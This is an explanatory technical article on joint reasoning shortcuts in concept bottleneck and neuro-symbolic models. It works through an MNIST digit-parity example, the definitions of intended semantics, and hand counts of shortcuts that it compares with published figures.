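# Joint reasoning shortcuts: when a model learns both its concepts and its inference rules

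## Concepts, inference layers and shortcuts under a fixed rule

A concept-based model is a neural network that makes predictions in two stages. The concept extractor maps an input, such as an image, to a few discrete variables with human-readable names, called concepts. The inference layer then maps the concept values to a label. This design is meant to let people see how the model reached a prediction. For example, a radiologist who wonders why a model graded a knee x-ray as severe arthritis can look up the concept values (bone spurs present, joint space narrow) and follow the rule from them to the grade.

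This only works if the concepts mean what their names suggest, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. Training data often contain inputs and labels but no concept values, so a model can learn wrong concepts that still produce the right labels. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut when the rule is given in advance. When the model also has to learn the rule, a joint reasoning shortcut occurs if the concepts, the rule or both are wrong but the model still gets every training label right.

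The mechanics are visible in a small task that Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call MNIST-SumParity in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is 1 if the sum of the two digits is odd and 0 if it is even. The concepts are the values of the two digits, so there are 100 possible concept pairs and only two labels. Images of a 7 and a 2 should give the concepts (7, 2) and then the label 1.

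### Given rules and learned rules

The best-known design with a learned inference layer is the concept bottleneck model. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resized one layer of an ordinary image classifier to have one unit per concept, and added a loss that trains each unit to match a human annotation. The concepts were 10 clinical variables for knee x-rays and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour, for bird photographs. A small trainable network, which for the birds was a single linear layer, then predicted the label from the concepts. Since the prediction depends on the image only through the bottleneck, a user can overwrite a concept value and see how the prediction changes. Koh and colleagues caution that users should not expect such corrections to work sensibly if the predicted concepts do not match the true ones.

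Neuro-symbolic models join neural perception to logical inference, and in many of them a person writes the rule. For the parity task the rule is "the label is 1 exactly when $c_1 + c_2$ is odd", and the inference layer then has nothing left to train. DeepProbLog, a logic programming language with neural networks attached, is the standard example. Its extractor assigns a probability to every concept vector $c$, and the inference layer adds up the probabilities of all the vectors from which the rule yields a given label:

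$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c \,:\, c \text{ yields } y} p(c \mid x)$$

Suppose the extractor is certain that the second digit is a 2, and for the first digit it gives probability 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 4. The label "odd" then gets probability 0.9, because 4 + 2 is even. If the 0.1 goes to 1 instead of 4, "odd" gets probability 1, because 7 + 2 and 1 + 2 are both odd. This small example already shows most of the problem behind reasoning shortcuts, since the model isn't penalized for being unsure whether the first digit is a 7 or a 1.

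Other systems use the rule differently. Semantic Loss turns it into a training penalty, Logic Tensor Networks translate it into fuzzy logic, and abductive learning infers concept values that would explain the label. The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) points out that these systems agree when the extractor puts all its probability on one concept vector, and each then outputs a label that ordinary logic allows. They differ only when the concept prediction is uncertain. All of them can therefore learn a shortcut that assigns definite but wrong concept values.

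Some neuro-symbolic models also learn the rule. For parity, such a model might hold a table with 100 cells, one per digit pair, and fill each cell with a 0 or a 1 during training. The important distinction for shortcuts is therefore between supplied and learned inference layers, rather than between the two families of models.

### Which training regimes supply concept labels

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training a bottleneck model, all of which use concept labels. As a control, they trained a "standard model" on task labels alone.

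| Regime | What trains the extractor | What trains the inference layer | Concept labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concept values, paired with task labels | Yes |
| Sequential | Concept labels | The trained extractor's predictions, paired with task labels | Yes |
| Joint | Task loss plus λ times the concept loss | The task loss, at the same time | Yes, for λ above 0 |
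| Joint, task labels only | Task loss | Task loss | No |

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes the usual view of the trade-offs between independent, sequential and joint training. Independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but the inference layer learns from true concept values and then receives noisy predictions. Sequential training removes that mismatch. Joint training often predicts labels best, though the concepts may drift from what their names mean, or their scores may carry extra information about the label (concept leakage).

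On the bird data, Koh and colleagues measured a species error of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, against 17.5% for the standard model. Concept error stayed near 3% in all three bottleneck regimes, but this is weaker evidence for joint training because they chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy among settings that kept concept accuracy high. These results show that joint training can preserve the concepts when every image has concept labels, but not what happens without those labels.

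Shortcuts are mainly a problem in the setting described in the table's last row. Annotating concepts is expensive, and developers of neuro-symbolic models usually leave the annotations out, expecting the rule to make the model learn the right concepts. The word "joint" can be misleading here, because Bortolotti and colleagues also train their models jointly but supply only task labels in their main comparison. The extractor therefore receives no direct information about what a concept should be.

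### Where the labels come from

To say that a concept is wrong, one needs an account of what the right one would have been. The literature on shortcuts gives it as a story about how the data arise. First comes a vector of true concepts $g$, drawn from some distribution $p^*(G)$; say (7, 2). The concepts then generate the image $x$: one person's 7 and another person's 2, with all the accidents of slant and pen. They also generate the label through the true rule $\beta^*$, here $\beta^*(7, 2) = 1$. In symbols,

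$$p^*(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p^*(G)}\big[\,p^*(x \mid g)\; p^*(y \mid g)\,\big]$$

The learner receives $x$ and $y$ but never $g$. The support of the training distribution is the set of concept vectors with positive probability. It has 100 members if every digit pair appears in training, and 75 if the only missing pairs are those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

Two assumptions make the analysis tractable. The first is that the input determines the concepts, so no handwritten digit in the data could be read as either a 1 or a 7. The second is that the concepts determine the label. This can fail if the set of concepts is too limited. For example, knowing only whether each digit is greater than 4 would not determine the parity of the sum. Both assumptions suit the parity task, but Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that they limit the theory's reach, since many real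 images are ambiguous and many real labels are noisy. The assumptions are useful here because they rule out noise as the cause if a model learns the wrong concepts.

Training looks for an extractor $f$ and an inference layer $\omega$ that maximise the expected log-likelihood, which is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

$$\max_{f,\,\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p^*}\big[\log\, \omega(f(x))_y\big]$$

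The best possible value is 0, which a model reaches by giving probability 1 to the correct label every time. The expression contains no term for the concepts.

It is awkward to reason about $f$ directly, because it acts on pixels. Bortolotti and colleagues replace it with a map $\alpha$ from true concepts to learned concepts. For a given $g$, take all the images that $g$ can generate and average the extractor's output over them. The companion map $\beta$ is what the inference layer does when it receives one definite concept vector $c$:

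$$\alpha(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*(X \mid g)}[f(x)], \qquad \beta(c) = \omega(\mathbb{1}\{C = c\})$$

In the intended solution under a given rule, $\alpha$ is the identity (a 7 comes out as a 7) and $\beta$ equals $\beta^*$.

Now restrict attention to deterministic solutions, where the extractor gives the same definite concept vector for essentially every image of a given $g$, and the inference layer gives one definite label for each concept vector. Every image of (7, 2) then receives the label $\beta(\alpha(7, 2))$, and the objective collapses into a sum over concept vectors:

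$$\sum_{g \,\in\, \text{support}} p^*(g)\, \log\, \beta(\alpha(g))_{\beta^*(g)}$$

No term in this sum can exceed 0. The total is therefore 0 only if every term is, and a term is 0 only if the model's label for that $g$ is the true one. Optimal training comes down to one condition:

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the support}$$

The condition constrains $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only in combination. About concept vectors outside the support it requires nothing at all.

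### The remainder shortcut

Hand the model the true parity rule, so that $\beta = \beta^*$, and let the training data cover all 100 digit pairs. Only $\alpha$ is left to learn. The identity satisfies the condition, of course. So does the map that replaces each digit by its remainder after division by 2:

$$\alpha(g_1, g_2) = (g_1 \bmod 2,\; g_2 \bmod 2)$$

This is because replacing a digit with its remainder subtracts an even number from it, and subtracting even numbers from a sum doesn't change its parity.

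| True digits | True sum | Learned concepts | Sum of learned concepts | Label in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2) | 9 | (1, 0) | 1 | odd |
| (4, 8) | 12 | (0, 0) | 0 | even |
| (3, 5) | 8 | (1, 1) | 2 | even |
| (6, 9) | 15 | (0, 1) | 1 | odd |

This is a reasoning shortcut, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines as a concept distribution that reaches the maximal training likelihood but differs from the true concepts. The model uses only two of the ten digit values. Mapping several true values to one learned value, as the model does here, is called concept collapse.

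Some shortcuts lose no information. For example, replacing each digit $d$ with $9 - d$ turns (7, 2) into (2, 7). The new sum is 18 minus the old one, so its parity is the same, and all ten values remain distinct. The map is still a mistake when the rule is given, because the rule's author meant the value 7 to stand for a seven.

A model can also spread its probability over several answers instead of settling on one wrong answer. Suppose the extractor gives every odd digit some probability distribution over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and every even digit some distribution over the even values. Under the DeepProbLog formula, the correct label still gets probability 1 whatever the distributions are, so there are infinitely many such extractors. Marconato and colleagues proved in 2023 that in models based on probabilistic logic, any mixture of deterministic optima is itself optimal. A particular architecture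 may be unable to express some of the mixtures, however. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the concept vectors reachable by label-preserving relabellings as a confusion set, and argues that a predictor ought to be uncertain across it. For the digits (7, 2), that set contains all 50 pairs with an odd sum.

Checking labels cannot reveal the remainder shortcut, because the shortcut model and the intended model give the same label on every pair of digits. They therefore have the same training loss, validation loss and test accuracy. More data would not help, since the data are already exhaustive and free of noise, and both models would fit any further images equally well. Running the same extractor on each digit separately blocks many other shortcuts but not this one, because the remainder map already treats the digits one at a time.

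Shortcuts also occur in practice. Bortolotti and colleagues gave DeepProbLog the true parity rule and trained it on labels alone. Over five random seeds, it averaged an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.99 on the labels and 0.43 on the concepts. The networks had learned messier relabellings than the pure remainder map, and these satisfied the rule just as well. The remainder map gets only the digits 0 and 1 right, which gives a concept accuracy of about 0.2 if the digits are equally common, while the trained models averaged 0.47.

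Marconato and colleagues accept in their 2026 overview that wrong concepts don't matter to anyone who wants only accurate labels on data like the training data, but they do matter when the concepts are used for something else. For example, the remainder extractor outputs 1 and 0 for 7 and 2, so adding its outputs gives 1 instead of 9. In the driving example from the 2023 paper, a car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. Its model learns to classify pedestrians as red lights, and the car still stops whenever it should. If the same extractor is then used in an ambulance whose rule permits driving through red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on during an emergency even when there are people in the road. Even in the original car, the explanation for stopping is false when the model classifies a pedestrian as a red light.

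So far the inference layer has been fixed at $\beta^*$, which constrains $\alpha$. For example, an extractor that outputs 3 for every even digit and 5 for every odd one fails under the given rule, because 3 + 5 is even and so every odd sum gets the wrong label. A model with a learnable table could keep this extractor and predict every training label correctly by setting the cells for (3, 5) and (5, 3) to 1 and those for (3, 3) and (5, 5) to 0. What else becomes possible when the model learns $\beta$ along with $\alpha$, and how wrong can the learned rule be while the model still predicts every training label correctly?

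## Digit parity with one kind of pair missing

A model that learns its own rule can subtract where it should add and still predict every training label correctly. Bortolotti and colleagues show this in their Example 3.5, which uses the parity task. The training set contains every pair of digits except the 25 with an even digit first and an odd digit second, such as (4, 7).

The extractor in the example outputs only the parity of each digit, 0 for even and 1 for odd. The inference layer then subtracts the second value from the first.

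| Kind of pair | Example | Learned concepts | $c_1 - c_2$ | Correct label | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (even, even) | (4, 8) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (odd, odd) | (3, 5) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (odd, even) | (7, 2) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| (even, odd) | (4, 7) | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | no |

Subtraction gives the correct label for all three kinds of training pair and −1 for the missing kind. It is the only linear function of the two parity values that fits the training data. If the layer computes $a c_1 + b c_2 + d$, the first row of the table gives $d = 0$, the third gives $a = 1$, and the second then gives $b = -1$. No linear function fits all four rows, so training on the missing pairs as well would have ruled out subtraction.

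Writing the output as −1 is slightly informal, because in the theory the inference layer must return one of the two labels. A layer that turned −1 into 0 would get every missing pair wrong, while one that took the absolute difference would get them all right. Both layers give the same outputs on the training data, because they differ only on the concept pair (0, 1), which no training image produces.

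### Intended semantics

The version with the absolute difference labels all 100 digit pairs correctly, but its extractor cannot distinguish a 3 from a 7. Bortolotti and colleagues set two criteria for success. Disentanglement requires each learned concept to correspond to a single true concept, up to a reversible renaming of its values. Generalization requires the extractor and the inference layer together to give the correct label for every concept vector, inside or outside the support.

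Their Definition 3.3 puts the two together. A model with $k$ concepts has the intended semantics if there are a permutation $\pi$ of the concepts and invertible functions $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_k$, one per concept, such that

$$\alpha(g) = \psi\big(P_\pi(g)\big), \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P_\pi^{-1}(\psi^{-1}(c))\big)$$

Here $P_\pi$ reorders the concepts, so with two digits it either leaves them in place or swaps them. Each $\psi_i$ renames the values of one concept and is invertible, so no two values get the same name. By the second equation, the inference layer must undo the renaming, undo the reordering, and then apply the true rule.

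Suppose a model swaps the two digits and then adds 1 to the value in the first slot, with 9 becoming 0. The pair (7, 2) becomes (2, 7) and then (3, 7). To find the label, the inference layer has to undo both steps, which gives back (7, 2), whose sum is odd. Adding 1 to one of the digits always changes the parity of the sum, so in terms of the learned values the rule is "the label is 1 exactly when $c_1 + c_2$ is even". This model has the intended semantics, even though its rule looks like the opposite of the right one.

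The renaming must act on one concept at a time. An extractor could instead output the last digit of the sum as its first concept and the second digit as its second, so that (7, 2) becomes (9, 2). This loses no information, because one can recover the 7 from the 9 and the 2. The rule "the label is 1 exactly when $c_1$ is odd" labels every pair correctly. But the first concept depends on both digits, so the model fails the definition.

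Bortolotti and colleagues prove in Lemma C.4 that a model that satisfies the definition also labels every concept vector correctly. Substituting the first equation into the second cancels the renaming and the reordering, leaving $\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)$ for every $g$. Optimal training guarantees this equality only on the support. The lemma covers new combinations of digits but not new styles of handwriting, because $\alpha$ averages over the images that the assumed data process generates.

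Under Definition 3.4, a joint reasoning shortcut is a model that attains the optimal log-likelihood but whose pair $(\alpha, \beta)$ lacks the intended semantics. A badly trained network that gets both concepts and labels wrong fails the likelihood condition, so it is not a joint shortcut. The parity extractor with the absolute difference is a joint shortcut, even though it never mislabels a pair. Whether a model is a shortcut also depends on the training distribution. Adding the 25 missing pairs means that subtraction no longer attains the optimal likelihood and stops being a joint shortcut, while the absolute difference remains one.

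### Matching learned values to names

The definition allows renaming because concepts learned from labels alone have no names attached. An extractor for one digit has ten output units. A given rule connects these units with digits to some extent, because it does arithmetic with their values. When the rule is a learned table, nothing in the training objective connects any unit with a particular digit, such as seven. One can shuffle the units, and shuffle the table's rows and columns to match, without changing any prediction. People therefore have to find out after training which unit stands for which digit before they can read the learned rule.

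For this step, Bortolotti and colleagues use images with known digits. They measure how strongly each learned value correlates with each true digit, then apply the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. To assess the learned rule, they translate the true digits into learned values with the same pairing and feed those values to the inference layer.

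One of the paper's concept bottleneck models, trained to predict the sum of two digits instead of its parity, shows why the matching step is necessary. Its learned table initially has an 8 in the cell for (0, 0) and a 0 in the cell for (7, 7), because the model uses the value 0 for images of a 4 and the value 7 for images of a 0. After matching, those cells contain 0 and 14, and the whole table is ordinary addition.

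Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that matching works only if the model has learned the true concepts apart from such shuffling. In the parity extractor, the value 1 stands for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so whichever of these names it receives will be wrong for the other four digits. One labelled image of each digit would be enough to expose this, because the five odd digits would produce the same value. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a way to supply the names earlier, for models with a given rule. One labelled image per digit serves as an anchor during learning, and the model has to assign concepts that agree with the anchors.

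### Three forms of joint shortcut

Bortolotti and colleagues distinguish joint shortcuts by whether the concepts, the rule, or both are wrong. They compare each learned part with the true one after allowing for renaming and reordering. All the models below fit the 75 training pairs perfectly, and the table gives their output for the missing pair (4, 7), whose correct label is 1.

| Model | Concepts for (4, 7) | Rule for label 1 | Output |
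|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | (4, 7) | the sum is odd | 1 |
| Wrong concepts, right rule | (0, 1) | the sum is odd | 1 |
| Right concepts, wrong rule | (4, 7) | the first value is odd and the second is even | 0 |
| Both wrong | (0, 1) | $c_1 - c_2$ equals 1 | −1 |

The model with wrong concepts and the right rule is the remainder shortcut from the fixed-rule setting, except that it has learned the parity rule itself. It labels (4, 7) correctly whichever remainder map it uses. Suppose the model processes each digit separately, as all the models in the experiments of Bortolotti and colleagues do, and that its rule is parity. Every (even, even) pair must get an even sum, so the learned values of all even digits must have the same parity, in both positions. The (odd, odd) pairs impose the same condition on the odd digits, and the (odd, even) pairs make the two parities differ. An even digit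 followed by an odd one therefore correctly gets an odd sum, even if the extractor assigns the digits the wrong values.

The argument fails if the extractor sees both images at once. It could then output (0, 0) for every (even, odd) pair without raising the training loss, and the correct rule would give the wrong label. Bortolotti and colleagues write in one place that joint shortcuts undermine generalization, and in another that they make failure on unseen data substantially more likely. The parity task supports the second, weaker claim, because a joint shortcut can label every unseen pair correctly.

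The model with correct concepts and a wrong rule recognizes every digit, but 25 of the 100 cells in its table correspond to the missing pairs and receive no training signal. The rule "odd first, even second" wrongly puts a 0 in all 25. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute many of the wrong rules in their experiments to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on functions simpler than the true one. Concept labels on the training images do not solve this problem, because the concepts are already correct. With full concept labels but no direct training of the rule, Bortolotti and colleagues' bottleneck model still did poorly on the missing pairs.

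Example 3.5 has both wrong concepts and a wrong rule, but this form can differ little from the one with only wrong concepts. A parity extractor produces only four of the 100 possible concept pairs, so the other 96 cells of a learned table do not affect any prediction. If the cells for those four pairs agree with the true rule and the rest contain random labels, the model has a wrong rule but makes the same predictions as it would with the right rule.

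### Adding 1 to every digit

Some extractors count as shortcuts under a given rule but not under a learned one. One such extractor adds 1 to every digit, with 9 becoming 0. This changes the parity of both digits, so their sum keeps its parity. For example, (7, 2) becomes (8, 3), whose sum of 11 is odd like the original 9, and (9, 4) becomes (0, 5), whose sum of 5 is odd like the original 13. The extractor therefore gets every label right with the true parity rule.

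When a person supplies the rule, this is a reasoning shortcut, like the earlier map from $d$ to $9 - d$. Bortolotti and colleagues count the shortcuts under a fixed rule in Corollary 3.7, and they exempt only the identity map. Marconato and colleagues give a smaller case with two bits, where the label indicates whether the bits differ. An extractor that flips both bits always leads to the right label, and they count it as a shortcut.

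When the model learns the rule, the add-one map satisfies Definition 3.3. Let $\pi$ leave the digits in place and let both $\psi_1$ and $\psi_2$ add 1 modulo 10. The definition then asks for an inference layer that subtracts 1 from each value and checks the parity of the sum. Subtracting 1 twice does not affect the parity, so that layer is the original rule:

$$\beta^*\big(\psi^{-1}(c)\big) = \beta^*(c)$$

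The extractor, the rule and every prediction are the same in both settings, and only the standard differs. Read literally, the add-one map would be acceptable under Definition 3.3 even with the rule fixed at $\beta^*$. Corollary 3.7 therefore does more than restrict the general theorem to one rule, because its proof uses the stricter standard from earlier work on reasoning shortcuts.

| Map applied to each digit | Parity rule given | Rule learned |
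|---|---|---|
| Leave it unchanged | intended | intended |
| Add 1 modulo 10 | shortcut | renaming |
| Exchange 1 and 2 | wrong training labels | renaming, if the table adapts |
| Take the remainder after division by 2 | shortcut | joint shortcut |

The change can also have the opposite effect. An extractor that exchanges 1 and 2 reads the pair (1, 4) as (2, 4), which gets the wrong label under the given rule, so this extractor cannot attain the optimal likelihood. A learned table can exchange the corresponding rows and columns, and the model then attains the same likelihood as the intended one.

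The standards differ because whoever supplies a rule in advance has already fixed what each value means, while with a learned rule, users can still name the values later. The renaming is harmless only if they do so. If someone moves the add-one extractor from the model into a calculator, the calculator will read 7 + 2 as 8 + 3 and return 11.

Calling parity concepts wrong assumes that the model should distinguish all ten digits. Bortolotti and colleagues note that several vocabularies, at different levels of detail, may suit the same task. If the true concepts were the digits' parities instead of their values, they would still determine the label, and the parity extractor would be correct. In a model that subtracted these parities, only the rule would then be wrong.

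### Spurious correlations

In a familiar kind of machine learning shortcut, a model relies on a feature that correlates with the label but does not cause it. For example, if every training pair with an odd sum were in blue ink, a network could learn to detect blue. Bortolotti and colleagues treat joint reasoning shortcuts as related but distinct. A spurious correlation can lead to a joint shortcut, but a joint shortcut can also arise without one.

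Example 3.5 contains both problems. In its training set, an even first digit always goes with the label 0, but only because certain pairs are missing. The subtraction rule depends on this coincidence, which a developer can remove in the usual way, by adding the missing pairs. Adding them does not rule out the parity extractor, which can still fit the labels of all 100 pairs if the model learns the label 1 for the concept pair (0, 1). The extractor does not rely on a confounding feature, because the parities of the two digits determine the label.

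## Counting the unintended solutions for digit parity

The parity extractor is one of many joint shortcuts that remain when training covers every digit pair. Bortolotti and colleagues give a formula for counting a task's joint shortcuts, and we can evaluate it by hand for a small version of the parity task.

The formula covers only deterministic solutions, of which there are finitely many. Theorem 3.6 gives the number of deterministic joint shortcuts as

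$$\sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the support}\big\} \;-\; C[\mathcal{G}]$$

The indicator is 1 for a pair that fits every training label and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts all the optimal deterministic solutions. $C[\mathcal{G}]$ is the number of these that have the intended semantics. If the difference is zero, there are no deterministic shortcuts. A later theorem in the same paper gives a condition under which this also rules out probabilistic shortcuts.

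When a person supplies the rule, $\beta$ is fixed at $\beta^*$ and the sum runs over extractors alone. Corollary 3.7 gives the number of shortcuts in that case:

$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big\{\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the support}\big\} \;-\; 1$$

The 1 stands for the identity map, the only extractor that counts as correct under a given rule.

$C[\mathcal{G}]$ is the number of ways to rename the values of each concept times the number of ways to reorder concepts that have equally many values. Each choice of renaming and reordering determines the matching rule, so it contributes exactly one pair $(\alpha, \beta)$. Two concepts with four values each give $4! \times 4! \times 2 = 1{,}152$ intended solutions. This count assumes that the model can rename the two digits' values differently. A model that runs the same extractor on both images must rename them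 the same way, so it has only $4! \times 2 = 48$.

### Four digits and a given rule

Suppose the digits run from 0 to 3 and all 16 pairs occur in training. A single extractor $a$ reads each image and returns one of four values. The model may store the two results in either order, so $\alpha(g_1, g_2)$ is either $(a(g_1), a(g_2))$ or $(a(g_2), a(g_1))$. The count follows from the paper's definitions, although the paper does not work through this case by hand.

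As in the ten-digit task, the parity rule forces digits of the same parity to get values of the same parity, and digits of different parity to get values of different parity. This leaves two kinds of extractor. One kind keeps the parity of every digit, so 0 and 2 each become 0 or 2, while 1 and 3 each become 1 or 3. That is two options for each of four digits, or 16 extractors. The other kind changes the parity of every digit, and there are 16 of those as well. With two possible orders for the results, the number of shortcuts is

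$$2 \times 32 - 1 = 63$$

Fifteen of the 63 unintended solutions keep all four digits distinct, and the other 48 merge at least two digits. One of the fifteen is the add-one map, with 3 becoming 0.

### Four digits and a learned rule

Now let the model learn the rule as a table with 16 cells, one for each pair of learned values.

For some extractors, no table gives the correct labels. If $a$ gives 1 and 2 the same value $v$, the pair (2, 2) requires a 0 in the cell $(v, v)$, while the pair (1, 2) requires a 1 in the same cell. The same conflict arises whenever an even digit and an odd digit share a value. Digits of equal parity can share a value without conflict, because swapping one for the other never changes the label.

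An extractor that uses $r$ different values can produce $r^2$ pairs. The training labels determine the cells for those pairs. The other $16 - r^2$ cells can each hold a 0 or a 1, since no image maps to them.

| Digits that share a value | Values used | Extractors | Free cells | Tables per extractor | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 with 2, and 1 with 3 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 4,096 | 49,152 |
| Only 0 with 2, or only 1 with 3 | 3 | 48 | 7 | 128 | 6,144 |
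| None | 4 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 24 |

In the first row, the even digits can take any of four values and the odd digits any of the remaining three, which makes 12 extractors. In the second, there are two ways to choose which digits to merge and $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ ways to assign the three values. Doubling for the order of the results and subtracting the intended solutions gives

$$2 \times (12 \times 2^{12} + 48 \times 2^{7} + 24) - 48 = 110{,}592$$

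The 48 intended solutions account for the entire last row of the table after doubling. So when training covers every pair, all 110,592 joint shortcuts merge digits, and none combines correct concepts with a wrong rule.

### Coarser concepts

Bortolotti and colleagues note that the count depends on how finely the true concepts divide the input, and that finer concepts may increase it. In an extreme case of the parity task, the true concepts are the parities of the two digits instead of their values, so each concept is a single bit. An extractor that maps 0 and 1 to the same value fits no table, which leaves the identity and the map that exchanges 0 and 1. Each uses all four cells of the table, so each fits only one table. With two possible orders of the concepts, there are four optimal solutions. $C[\mathcal{G}]$ is also $2! \times 2 = 4$, so there are no joint shortcuts.

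When the rule is given, Corollary 3.7 yields three shortcuts for the same two bits, although the same four extractors are optimal. The difference comes entirely from the stricter standard for given rules. Comparing the two counts therefore mixes two effects, because a learned rule allows more solutions and is also judged by a standard that accepts more of them.

### The published counts

In an appendix, Bortolotti and colleagues report counts for larger versions of the task. They extended an existing program for counting reasoning shortcuts, and for the hardest cases they used approxMC, which estimates how many solutions a logical formula has without listing them. The hand method also works for more digits, because it only requires counting the ways to group the even digits and the ways to group the odd ones. The table below gives the hand-calculated counts, with the published estimates in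 brackets.

| Digits | Rule given | Rule learned | Rule learned, unused cells ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 (11) | 384 (384) | 12 (12) |
| 4 | 63 (63) | 110,592 (1.11 × 10⁵) | 120 (127) |
| 5 | 359 (370) | 1.16 × 10⁸ (1.16 × 10⁸) | 1,480 (1,400) |
| 6 | 2,915 (2,980) | 4.59 × 10¹¹ (4.45 × 10¹¹) | 18,060 (17,400) |
| 7 | 24,191 (25,600) | 7.98 × 10¹⁵ (8.08 × 10¹⁵) | 273,084 (261,000) |
| 8 | 262,143 (262,000) | 5.26 × 10²⁰ (5.39 × 10²⁰) | 4,354,000 (4,210,000) |

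All the estimates are within 6% of the hand count. The published figures fit only if $N$ is the number of digits, so that the digits run from 0 to $N - 1$. The appendix instead describes them as running from 0 to $N$, which would make five digits for $N = 4$. Five digits would have 359 shortcuts under the given rule, but the published row for $N = 4$ has 63. The main text makes the same mistake when it gives 64 shortcuts and about 100 thousand joint shortcuts for digits "in the range [0, 4]". Both figures are for the digits 0 to 3, and the 64 appears to include the intended solution.

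The published table does not include the full task with ten digits, for which the same method gives 39,062,499 shortcuts when the rule is given and about $1.8 \times 10^{32}$ when the model learns it.

These figures are for models that process the two images separately with one extractor. Bortolotti and colleagues write that the situation is similar without this restriction, except that all the counts "grow proportionally". The growth is very large even for four digits. An extractor that sees both images at once can map each of the 16 digit pairs to any of the 16 concept pairs. Under the given rule, eight of those have the right parity, so there are $8^{16}$ optimal extractors, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, instead of 64. If the rule is learned as well, one can choose which $m$ cells of the table hold a 1. The eight odd-sum pairs must then go to those cells and the eight even-sum pairs to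 the rest, which gives

$$\sum_{m=0}^{16} \binom{16}{m}\, m^8\, (16-m)^8 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

optimal solutions. Processing each digit separately therefore removes nearly all the shortcuts in this task, although the remaining 110,592 are still enough to make the concepts unreliable.

### Cells that no image reaches

Most of the gap between 63 and 110,592 comes from table cells that don't affect any prediction. The parity extractor, for example, leaves 12 cells free. Under Theorem 3.6, the 4,096 ways to fill them count as separate joint shortcuts, although they all produce the same concepts and label for any given image. Extractors that use only two values account for exactly eight ninths of the 110,592.

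Bortolotti and colleagues therefore report a second count, which they call non-redundant. It treats two rules as identical if they agree on every concept pair that the extractor outputs. Each extractor in the four-digit case then has only one table, and the count falls to

$$2 \times (12 + 48 + 24) - 48 = 120$$

So about 99.9% of the joint shortcuts for four digits are duplicates in this sense. With eight digits, each distinct shortcut appears on average about $10^{14}$ times in the full count.

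The duplicates can cause problems. Someone who prints the learned table to understand the model will see arbitrary entries alongside meaningful ones. If a user corrects a concept by hand, the corrected pair may fall in a cell that training never updated, so the label could be wrong even though the correction was right. But the duplicates do not make the model's predictions on digit images less reliable.

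The number of distinct shortcuts also grows faster when the rule is learned. To compare like with like, one should leave out the one-to-one relabellings, which count as shortcuts only under the given rule, and compare the extractors that merge digits:

| Digits | Merging extractors, rule given | Merging extractors, rule learned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 120 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 259,840 | 4,354,000 | 17 |
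| 10 | 39,004,900 | about 1.66 × 10⁹ | 43 |

The extra extractors are those that output values with the wrong parities for the given rule, such as the earlier one that outputs 3 for even digits and 5 for odd ones.

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude from their table that learning the intended semantics from labels is harder when the rule is not given in advance. The distinct counts support this, but much less dramatically than the headline figures of $2.6 \times 10^5$ and $5.4 \times 10^{20}$. Neither count is a probability, because the formula gives a table full of random entries the same weight as a simple one, while training does not pick solutions at random and may strongly prefer some. A count above zero means the labels cannot exclude a shortcut, but its size does not determine how often a network will learn one.

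### Removing the (even, odd) pairs

The same method measures the effect of the gap in the training data from Example 3.5. With four digits, the gap consists of four of the 16 pairs: (0, 1), (0, 3), (2, 1) and (2, 3).

An even digit and an odd digit still cannot share a value. The pairs (2, 2) and (1, 2) are both still in the training data, and they make contradictory demands on the shared cell. The possible extractors are therefore the same as before, but the training labels now determine fewer cells of the table. If the extractor uses $i$ values for the even digits and $j$ for the odd ones, the (even, even) pairs determine $i^2$ cells, the (odd, odd) pairs $j^2$ and the (odd, even) pairs $ij$. The $ij$ cells for an even digit followed by an odd one are now free as well. An extractor that merges both pairs of digits has 13 free cells instead of 12, one that merges a single pair has nine instead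 of seven, and one that keeps all the digits distinct has four instead of none. The number of joint shortcuts is now

$$2 \times (12 \times 2^{13} + 48 \times 2^{9} + 24 \times 2^{4}) - 48 = 246{,}480$$

| Four digits | All 16 pairs in training | (Even, odd) pairs missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts, rule given | 63 | 63 |
| Joint shortcuts, rule learned | 110,592 | 246,480 |
| Of these, correct concepts and wrong rule | 0 | 720 |
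| Of these, wrong on at least one missing pair | 0 | 135,888 |

Under the given rule, the missing pairs do not change the count, because the remaining pairs already impose the same conditions on the extractor.

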